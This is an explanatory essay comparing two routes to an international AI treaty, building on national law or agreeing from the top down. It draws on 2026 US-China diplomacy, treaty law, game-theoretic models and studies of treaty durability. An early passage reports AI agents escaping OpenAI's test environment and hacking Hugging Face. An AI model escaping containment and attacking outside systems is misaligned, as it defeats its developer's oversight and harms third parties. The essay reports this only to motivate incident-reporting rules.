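# Building an International AI Treaty on National Regulation or From the Top Down

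## What are the two ways of reaching an international AI agreement?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), two or more governments accept common duties. These may cover what companies must do before releasing a model, what governments tell each other when something goes wrong, or which decisions armies may leave to a machine. Much of the diplomacy of 2026 concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.

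Governments can reach an international AI agreement in two ways. They can build it on national law by taking rules that already bind AI companies at home and linking them across borders. Or they can build it from the top down, with their leaders agreeing on terms first and changing national law afterwards, if at all.

### One duty by two routes

One example is the duty to report a serious AI incident. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment where their developer, OpenAI, was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Other governments have an interest in hearing about the next such incident quickly, since its target may be in their territory.

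Suppose one country passes a law requiring any company that trains a frontier model to report a serious incident to a regulator within three days. The law defines "serious", names the regulator and sets a fine for failing to report. A second country passes a similar law. Later the two governments agree that each regulator will forward reports that concern the other country, and that both will use the same definition of "serious". The agreement links two reporting systems that already operate, so if it collapsed, companies in both countries would still have to report to their own regulators.

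Suppose the presidents of two countries promise to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Their promise doesn't oblige companies in either country to report anything. Each government can pass on only what it learns from its intelligence services, the press or companies that volunteer information. To get more, it needs a new law or an existing legal power that covers the case.

The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes governing AI through domestic regulation, whose effects spill over into other countries, from governing it through new international institutions. An agreement built on national law combines elements of both, because national statutes impose the duties and diplomacy links those statutes across countries.

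### The legal instruments

The word "treaty" has two meanings that are often confused. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "convention" counts. In US constitutional law, the word covers only an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present have approved.

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state if its government must still ratify it. A state ratifies a treaty by formally agreeing to be bound by it, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents.

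Even a ratified treaty may have little effect inside a country until the legislature passes implementing legislation, the national law that carries out the treaty's requirements. For example, the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act, which set duties for the chemical industry, until October 1998. For about eighteen months, the United States was bound by the treaty, but its own law did not yet fully require companies to comply.

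US practice offers three routes to a binding agreement:

- The president submits the agreement to the Senate, where two-thirds of those present must vote for it.
- Both houses of Congress approve it by ordinary majorities, as with any law. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this route in 1993 and won 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a two-thirds majority.
- The president concludes it alone, relying on powers that the Constitution already gives to the office.

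Americans call the second and third of these routes "executive agreements." The first two differ little for another government, because both create a treaty in the sense of the Vienna Convention, bind the United States as a whole, and require lawmakers to vote for the result. An agreement that a president makes alone can also bind the country internationally, but it generally cannot create a new duty for a company unless a statute supports it. A partner that wants American AI developers to change their conduct therefore has reason to ask which route Washington intends to take.

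A political commitment ranks below all of these because it is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) assembled two databases with more than 3,000 such agreements by the United States. They argue that executive agreements have been replacing Senate treaties for decades and that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both. The domestic rules for binding agreements have not traditionally applied to non-binding ones. The executive branch did not collect non-binding agreements centrally, and it did not systematically report them to Congress or disclose them to the public. Bradley and colleagues think recent legislation partly fixes this but leaves substantial gaps.

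### Sequence and consent

An international agreement can build on national rules that already exist, or it can be made from the top down, before those rules exist. Either kind can be made with or without domestic consent, meaning approval by bodies other than the executive that negotiated it, such as a legislature. Real agreements include all four combinations, although people often talk as if those built on national law were democratic and top-down ones were made by leaders in private.

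| | A legislature consented | Executives acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| **National law came first** | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: US law from 1977, international text in 1997, Senate approval in 1998 | San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, 2026: ten governments promise to cooperate in enforcing rules that each has at home |
| **The deal came first** | Chemical Weapons Convention: US signature in 1993, Senate approval in 1997, implementing act in 1998 | US-China channel for AI incidents, 2026: two leaders agree on it, and no duty for companies comes with it |

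The table simplifies, because the same agreement can build on existing national law in one country and work from the top down in another. The United States had made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials twenty years before the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its convention against such bribery. Many of the other parties had no such law and had to write one.

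Ten countries signed the less familiar San Francisco Declaration at a State Department retreat on 15 November 2026: the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). They stress cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and plan working groups to carry this out. Press accounts mention no vote in any of the ten legislatures.

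Starting with national law also does not guarantee that a legislature chose the particular duty. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies headquartered in China from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. The department wrote the rule itself, under powers Congress had delegated to it earlier. Conversely, a parliament that requires companies to report incidents to its own regulator has not thereby agreed to let a foreign government read the reports.

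### The diplomacy of 2026

A US delegation met Chinese officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The official dialogue then lapsed for two years. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

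The details came with Xi's state visit to the United States in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI as item seven. The two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and on a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American account calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology.

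Everything in that item belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. It takes the form of a political commitment, listed among the summit's outcomes. Two governments can set up a communication channel without a statute. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A national reporting law has to define both before anyone can enforce it. An opinion piece in an Indian newspaper, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), contrasts the channel with the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, which worked because both capitals understood what a nuclear incident was.

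In mid-November the incident mechanism was still not operating, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to sources interviewed by Reuters and cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use that month's meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

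Trump and Xi met at that gathering, in Shenzhen, on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). According to VOA, no written statement after the talks contained this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also gave no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would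 monitor compliance.

An unwritten understanding cannot be a treaty under the Vienna Convention. But the lack of legislation matters less here than for incident reports, because a president commands the armed forces and can order them to keep a human in charge without asking any company to do anything. A successor could reverse that order. A national law imposing the same duty exists only in draft. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability and judgment as the US military adopts AI, but Congress had passed neither when Frudd wrote in late November.

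The third initiative is a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September. It opened with 22 signatures, from leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability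 thresholds.

The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Only national executives signed, so on consent it belongs in the right-hand column. The Call leaves open whether national regulation or an international institution comes first. Its first two requests, for mandatory testing and shared incident reports, point towards national law, because a law has to make testing mandatory and companies have to file their reports with somebody. The third could lead to an institution that governments design together before most of them have regulated anything.

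Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University made a case for starting small. She said that a formal US-China agreement "may be near impossible" and that the two leaders needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but without destroying "trillions of dollars of value". If that happened, the process would be top-down, with the leaders reaching an understanding first and the law following. As of late November, the next scheduled step was another meeting between the two leaders at a Group of 20 gathering in Florida in December, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation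 after Nvidia whiplash*.

### Who could gain power, and the two claims

Power concentration here means a shift of control within a country to a few people, at the expense of legislatures, courts, lower levels of government, firms or the public. The Tribune raises a related worry, that two great powers will settle the rules for everyone else. An agreement could have either effect without the other.

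Any working rule gives somebody new authority, such as a regulator's power to demand incident reports. It matters how few people hold that power and whether anyone outside their circle can check them. If reports go only to the president's office, the president learns of every serious failure at every AI company before lawmakers do and chooses which ones the public hears about. A security agency could learn how to break into computer networks from reports of models doing so. In a one-party state, the ruling party may itself be part of the official channel, as in Geneva in 2024, when the Chinese delegation included a Communist Party foreign affairs office alongside the ministries. A company with friends in government could profit from a definition of "serious incident" that covers its rivals' products but not its own.

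Two claims about the choice of route need testing. The first is that parties keep to agreements for longer, including after a change of government, when those agreements are built on national law. The second is that top-down agreements can give a few people more power at home, because a leader can return from a summit with an international obligation that no legislature chose and use it to justify new powers. Both claims are about whether national law or the international agreement comes first, but it is easy to mistake evidence about legislative consent for evidence about that order. For example, when a president abandons a deal that a predecessor made alone, the cause may be the missing vote in Congress, the missing national law, or both.

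## Why might an agreement built on national law hold better?

A government can break an international agreement because it wants to, or because it cannot get its own country to carry it out. Existing national law makes both less likely, for different reasons.

### Bargaining at two levels

The distinction comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, the people whose support each negotiator needs at home decide whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratify" more loosely than lawyers do, to mean any decision at home that an agreement needs to take effect. A labour union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity plan can therefore defeat ratification, just as a senate can.

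He calls the set of Level I agreements that would win enough support at home the "win-set". Negotiators can reach a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap, and the voting rule affects the size of each. Suppose 60 US senators would accept shared incident reports and 45 would accept a limit on the computing power that companies use to train AI. The American win-set would include only the reports if approval took an ordinary majority, and neither measure under the two-thirds rule for treaties.

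A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything more generous. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also raises the risk that ratification will fail and the government will be unable to keep its promise. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could keep. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress did not ratify that part of the deal.

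If the law already exists, much of this risk disappears. A president who promises to forward incident reports that American companies must already file needs much less from Congress than one who promises reports that no statute requires. The other government can also read the statute to see what to expect. Putnam found that negotiators are often badly informed about politics in the other country, and that doubts about ratification lead them to demand more in return for a deal. However, existing laws limit what the agreement can contain, unless legislators pass new ones.

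Putnam's main case is nevertheless a deal that leaders made before enacting it at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free US oil prices from government control by the end of 1980. Congress had blocked decontrol for years. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted, so he had every opportunity to renege, but in April 1979 he ordered gradual decontrol. The participants fulfilled almost every pledge. Putnam argues that this happened because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that the other governments were demanding. Carter could also act by administrative order. Bonn suggests that a top-down agreement can hold when leaders have allies at home and the legal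 power to do what they promise.

### What a statute adds once the deal is in force

A president can drop a political commitment with an announcement. Repealing a US statute requires a bill passed by both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or a veto override. Opponents can delay repeal at every stage, so a new government that dislikes an agreement may leave the underlying law alone. In *The Future of Embedded International Law*, Alter describes writing international law into domestic legal orders as a long-game strategy that can outlive a period of authoritarian rule. She also asks how authoritarian governments remove such law or work around it. Even without repeal, an executive can stop enforcing a statute. An agency rule made under delegated powers gives weaker protection than a statute, because the agency can usually withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

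Over time, some people also come to depend on the law. A regulator hires staff whose budgets and careers depend on it, and companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay as well. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) argues that some companies lobby for climate rules that raise their own costs because the rules shift market share towards companies that can adjust cheaply. Kennard gives the example of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that vocally supported the carbon-trading bill before Congress in 2009, although aluminium makers were particularly at risk of losing business to foreign suppliers.

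An AI developer that has already built a testing team might defend mandatory testing for the same reason. But AI companies have also lobbied against regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that technology lobbyists turned Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. A law therefore gains business defenders only if some companies can comply more cheaply than others and care more about their domestic rivals than their foreign ones.

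Compliance checks can also begin sooner if countries already enforce their own AI laws. A national regulator may have several years of incident reports, inspectors who know the large data centres, and a record of which companies file late. Regulators in two countries can compare these records as soon as their governments authorise it, whereas governments that start with an international promise must first decide who will collect the information and in what form. National records are useful for checking compliance only if they cover the same things in both countries.

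Finally, outsiders can monitor a public law and its enforcement. Foreign governments can read a repeal bill months before it passes. A court may publish evidence that a company evaded testing, or that a minister told the regulator to ignore it, and legal protection may encourage an employee to report what inspectors missed. Burke-White and Slaughter, in *The Future of International Law is Domestic*, argue more broadly that international law will matter through its ability to "backstop, strengthen, and compel" domestic law and institutions. The benefit is smaller in countries without a free press or independent courts, where the government can hide breaches.

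### An illustrative calculation

A simple repeated game with illustrative payoffs shows how these mechanisms combine. In each period, two states each choose between restraint in AI development and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A state that cheats by racing while its rival shows restraint gets 5. The rival discovers the cheating at the end of the period, and both states race in every later period.

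Three quantities decide whether a state keeps the deal:

- d is the weight that a government puts on the next period. If d is 0.8, a payoff one period from now counts for four-fifths as much as the same payoff today.
- q is the chance, in each period, that a change of government in either country ends the deal and both states start racing.
- c is the one-off cost to a government of breaking its own law, through lawsuits, resignations or a fight in parliament.

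Each state can count on 1 per period from racing, so it is easiest to measure everything as a gain above 1. Restraint brings a gain of 2 now. It brings another 2 in the next period if the deal survives, which is worth 2d(1 - q) today, and so on. The total is:

2 + 2d(1 - q) + 2[d(1 - q)]² + ... = 2 / [1 - d(1 - q)]

Cheating brings a gain of 4 once, minus c, and nothing afterwards. Restraint therefore holds if:

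2 / [1 - d(1 - q)] ≥ 4 - c

For any c below 4, this rearranges to:

d(1 - q) ≥ (2 - c) / (4 - c)

If d is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the left side is 0.4. When breaking the deal carries no legal cost, c is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, so restraint fails because staying in the deal is worth about 3.3 and cheating is worth 4. When c is 1, the threshold falls to one third and restraint holds, because the value of cheating drops to 3.

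A law can also help by lowering q. Even with no legal penalty for breaking the deal, restraint holds in this example once q is 0.375 or less, because a deal that is likely to survive the next election is worth more to both sides. This matters for an agreement with China, where c may be small because no independent court can make the leadership obey a statute. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined how a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI would fare in China and concluded that it would probably struggle because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party systems. But q is the same for both states, so if an American law makes the deal more likely to survive a new president, Beijing has more to lose by cheating, even if Chinese law does little to restrain it.

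The result is just as sensitive to how bad a race would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model with two blocs and assumes that an uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both. If mutual racing is worth 0 instead of 1 in the example above, restraint is as good as cheating at q = 0.5, even without any help from the law. Two governments might therefore keep a promise with no legal backing if they fear a race enough, or break a statute if they both expect to win.

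### Easy promises

An agreement among countries with national AI laws may change nothing, even if nearly all of them comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that clearer rules, technical help and better ways of settling disputes mattered more than punishment.

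Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may choose treaties they will find easy to keep.

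A treaty's importance depends on how much it changes a state's behaviour. Downs and colleagues call this the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, several respected treaties are shallow. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, limited launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

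Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 percent reduction, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent. Similarly, if a stricter deal in the AI example raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 4 and the payoff from cheating from 5 to 8, with d and q as before, c has to be at least 2, so the legal cost that protected the weaker deal is no longer enough.

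An agreement that only links existing laws requires little of its members at first, and the countries that passed those laws may have wanted to comply anyway. This is a serious problem for the claim that national law makes agreements last, and any historical comparison of agreements with and without domestic legal backing has to account for it.

Still, today's law may be the wrong baseline for judging an agreement's depth. Without an agreement, countries might weaken their AI laws for fear of falling behind. Baker and colleagues think this was already happening in 2025, when lawmakers in the United States and China appeared to be retreating from more ambitious proposals. If so, an agreement that stopped two countries from repealing their testing laws would be deeper than it looked, even though it added no new duty.

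Downs and colleagues count domestic law among the ways states enforce agreements, and they point out that European law penetrated member states' domestic law as European integration deepened. Their objection is about what high compliance proves, so national law could still provide the enforcement that a demanding AI agreement would need.

### A law that is slow to repeal

The delay that discourages a government from leaving an agreement can also keep it bound by the terms after its rival has left. Even if the United States withdrew from a treaty that limits training runs, a statute imposing the limit would still apply to American companies until Congress changed it.

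Members might need to leave an agreement quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that an agreement capping the computing power used for training let members withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside it obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The right to withdraw would be almost useless to a member whose legislature needed a year to repeal its own limit.

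Slow repeal also makes cheating more attractive to the other side. In the illustrative game, if one state's law keeps it restrained for one extra period after its rival cheats, the rival collects 5 twice. At d = 0.8, the rival then gains 7.2 from cheating before any legal cost, compared with 4 when the victim can respond immediately. The rival's own c would have to be nearly 3.9 to deter cheating. National law therefore gives the most protection when a country that cheats faces a high legal cost and a country that has been cheated can suspend its own law quickly.

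A law with both properties is hard to write. If a president can suspend the limits by declaring that a rival has cheated, the president can also declare it falsely. Requiring a regulator or court to confirm the breach makes abuse harder but takes longer. Some proposals try to avoid the problem with laws that take effect only when a rival acts. Finke also warns against making exit too difficult, because a government that sees no acceptable way out is more likely to violate the agreement.

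### Breaches that nobody can see

The calculation assumed that each state discovers cheating after one period. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, disputes that assumption in *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026. R Street supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but opposes the United States signing any agreement that binds its AI industry.

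R Street bases the argument on two treaties. In 1934 Japan withdrew from the system of the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited battleship tonnage, and began to build freely. The remaining members had spent years organising their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while it secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI carries a high risk of both withdrawal and secret violation, partly because an observer cannot distinguish a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. In its words, "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain."

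In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), McBride and R Street senior fellow Thierer similarly argue that monitors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which competing states are very unlikely to grant.

Secrecy makes cheating much harder to deter in the illustrative game. If a breach has only a 50% chance of being discovered in each period, cheating brings an expected gain of 5 before the legal cost, and c must be about 1.7 to deter it. A secret breach may also carry no legal cost, because courts and opposition politicians can't punish a breach they don't know about.

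However, tonnage was a less reliable measure than R Street suggests. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to some it knew of or suspected. The United States itself built two aircraft carriers of almost 36,000 tons under a 33,000-ton limit. These facts strengthen R Street's general warning about arms treaties but weaken its claim that AI is uniquely difficult.

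Cheating is easier to detect when a treaty requires something inspectors can check. For decades, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and ships discharged many times the legal amount. After 1978 the rules also required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ships without the right certificate risked detention at a cost of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The closest equivalent in AI is probably large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues study how to verify rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and those chips need buildings and electricity. Even a perfect count of computing power would not show how dangerous a model is, so states would still have to decide whether a limit on computing power addressed the risk they cared about.

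National regulators can help most with checking what companies declare. They can require a developer to report a training run, compare the report with the data centre's records and interview staff. They can also search for computing that a company has hidden. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a domestic regulator has legal authority over entities at home but limited reach abroad. American inspectors cannot enter a Chinese data centre just because China has a similar law. The United States would depend on Chinese inspectors, or on an agreement that let its own inspectors in.

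Chinese inspectors might be good at catching a company that deceives Beijing, but they would be unreliable at reporting violations by Beijing itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the main threat to an international agreement. It therefore sets a high standard for verification and enforcement, which should make a prohibited training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. Ordinary company regulation was not designed to meet that standard. The Soviet biological weapons programme belonged to the state, so stricter Soviet regulation of private laboratories would not have exposed it.

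Some methods of verifying compliance do not rely on the other state's regulators. Baker and colleagues describe six, including security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

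R Street's objection is therefore strongest against limits on what a country may build. If the United States capped its companies' training runs and China secretly ignored the same cap, American companies could lose their lead before Washington found out. Cheating on duties such as incident reporting does less damage. If China concealed an incident, the United States would lose a warning, but its regulator would still receive reports from American companies, and those companies could keep developing their models.

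## Have agreements with domestic legal backing lasted longer?

In the United States, agreements approved by the Senate have tended to outlast those made in other ways. The main evidence is a statistical study, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019). But Senate approval is a form of domestic consent, and we can't infer from it whether national law came before the agreement. We therefore have to rely mostly on individual cases to test whether existing law helps agreements last.

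### Nyarko's study

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway had argued that treaties were less reliable than agreements approved by both houses of Congress. A president can usually leave a treaty more easily, and many treaties need a separate implementing law that Congress may never pass. Nyarko tested her claim by comparing how long the two kinds of agreement stayed in force.

The data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. About 5 percent were Senate-approved treaties. The rest were executive agreements, most of them based on statutes in which Congress had authorised a whole class of agreements in advance.

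The State Department publishes an annual list called *Treaties in Force*, and a companion guide lists the agreements that have dropped off it since the previous edition. Nyarko counted an agreement as having broken down in the year it disappeared from the list. About 20 percent did so during the period. This measure requires no judgment about whether either side kept its promises, but it counts an agreement that expired on schedule the same way as one that a president withdrew from.

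Nyarko then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. The method can include agreements that were still in force when the data ended, even though nobody knows how long they will last. The main version, a Cox model, estimates the hazard, meaning the rate at which agreements that have survived to a given age then end:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × e^(b × treaty + other factors)

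Here "treaty" is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. In every version b was negative, which means that treaties ended at a lower rate than executive agreements.

Treaties might last longer because they cover steadier subjects or friendlier countries. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 categories) and the partner country. Some versions of the analysis also controlled for the share of Senate seats held by the president's party and whether the two parties divided control of government. Others replaced the seat share with a score for how easily the president could get legislation through the Senate. The result also held in a different statistical model.

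The dataset doesn't separate executive agreements authorised by Congress from those a president made alone. Earlier studies estimate that presidents made 5 to 6 percent of all agreements alone. Nyarko assumed that these were the shortest-lived agreements and removed up to 10 percent of the sample on that basis, but treaties still lasted longer.

Nyarko estimates that a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50 percent chance of breaking down by 2012, against 15 percent for a comparable treaty. These figures probably overstate the gap a little, because in the working paper they appear to be cumulative hazards, which sum risk over time and are not quite probabilities. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 - e^(-H), so 0.5 and 0.15 become about 39 and 14 percent. The working paper's survival curves give nearly the same figures, 40 and 14 percent, so the executive agreement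 is still almost three times as likely to have ended.

The "typical" agreement in this estimate is a defence agreement with Mexico under President Ronald Reagan. Only 1 percent of defence agreements in the data were treaties, so the estimate for a treaty depends heavily on assuming that the treaty form has a similar effect across subject areas.

Nyarko explains the gap using the work of the political scientist Lisa Martin. A president needs time and favours to win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so one who expects to abandon a deal has little reason to try. Other governments can therefore take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president is serious. If Martin is right, the gap should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate and a treaty is hardest to get approved. It was slightly wider then. Treaties ended at about 27 percent of the rate for executive agreements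 when support was low, and at about 31 percent when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because no president in the period could reach two-thirds without votes from the other party.

### Does a long life show commitment?

Many agreements end because the parties wanted them to. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out intended duration, which she considers the most important influence on how long an agreement stays on the list. She points out that nobody calls a treatment a failure when the patient stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed.

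In one of her examples, American food aid, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on surplus farm goods in the 1950s and 1960s, changing the products and quantities as markets changed. The cooperation lasted even though each agreement was short. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also had a fixed term, because Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas while African producers expected to expand. Members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

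Koremenos also compared 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random sample of 234 in the United Nations Treaty Series. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. These differences could explain much of the gap Nyarko found, even if governments took both kinds of agreement equally seriously. Koremenos adds that some permanent treaties last because they are too vague to require much, which is similar to Downs and colleagues' argument about easy promises.

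Governments negotiating over AI face the same kind of uncertainty. If two governments agreed on testing rules for three years and then replaced them because models had changed, Nyarko's method would count that as a breakdown, even though both had kept their promises.

The list also doesn't show why an agreement disappeared. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, notes that the United States may have withdrawn, the other country may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced the agreement with a new one. Only an American withdrawal is useful evidence about American reliability. An agreement can also stay on the list while a party violates it or after everyone has forgotten it. Swaine calls the forgotten ones "zombie pacts".

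He also doubts that foreign governments usually choose between a treaty and an executive agreement based on which is more reliable. Senators often make the choice. They demanded the treaty form for the SALT II arms agreement and for the US-Russian nuclear reductions of 2002, although Moscow had asked for a binding agreement in the second case. Senators may insist on a vote when an agreement is very important, and such agreements may last longer whatever their legal form. Treaties make up 20 percent of the multilateral agreements in Nyarko's data, compared with 5 percent of all the agreements in it.

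### Which deals reach the Senate

A president may also send the Senate the deals that the country already expects to keep. Suppose that half of 1,000 possible agreements have a 10 percent chance of ending within thirty years and half have a 70 percent chance. The president submits 50 of the safer ones to the Senate and makes the other 950 as executive agreements. Even if the Senate's vote has no effect on how long agreements last, 10 percent of the treaties will end within thirty years, compared with about 42 percent of the executive agreements. Nyarko's controls account for differences in president, subject and country, but not for differences in what negotiators privately expect.

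Taylor (2019), a former lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, describes this selection in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*. In 2012, after a campaign by homeschooling activists, a treaty on the rights of people with disabilities fell short of the required two-thirds, with 61 votes to 38. The committee's staff then concentrated on treaties that could pass unanimously and tried to keep outside groups from noticing them. Seventeen passed in six years, on subjects such as extradition, maritime boundaries and fishing. Apart from Montenegro's entry into NATO, the Senate approved nothing more prominent in that time. Later presidents would probably be less eager to cancel a fisheries treaty than a nuclear deal with Iran.

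Martin's theory also involves selection. If presidents choose treaties when they already mean to keep a promise, the treaty form reveals their commitment but doesn't create it. Forcing a reluctant president to submit an AI agreement to the Senate might then prevent some weak agreements but otherwise do little to make agreements last.

None of this tests whether national regulation helps agreements last, because Nyarko did not record whether a law already imposed the agreed duties. A Senate vote can precede regulation by years, and an executive agreement can rest on an old statute. For example, Congress authorised the food-aid deals in a 1954 law, and they were short by design. But that law allowed the government to sell grain and did not regulate companies as an AI testing law would. Swaine adds that a statute from Congress implementing a treaty need not affect whether the treaty stays in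 force. A useful test would record the domestic law in place at signing and separate withdrawals from planned expiries. Without one, the better evidence comes from agreements whose domestic history is well known.

### Seven agreements compared

| Agreement | Related US law when the United States joined or decided | Senate vote | Outcome for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Ban on most CFC aerosols since 1978 | 83–0 in 1988 | Still a member |
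| Kigali Amendment to it, 2016 | AIM Act of 2020, with similar cuts | 69–27 in 2022 | Bound since January 2023 |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | No national limit on carbon dioxide | None on the protocol; 95–0 for a resolution opposing such terms | Signed, never ratified |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | A power-plant rule that the Supreme Court had suspended | None | Joined 2016, left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 |
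| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Sanctions laws that the president could waive | None in favour; opponents won 58 of the 60 votes they needed to advance a bid to block it | Left 2018 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Not applicable to companies; it limited government weapons | 88–2 in 1972 | Left 2002 |
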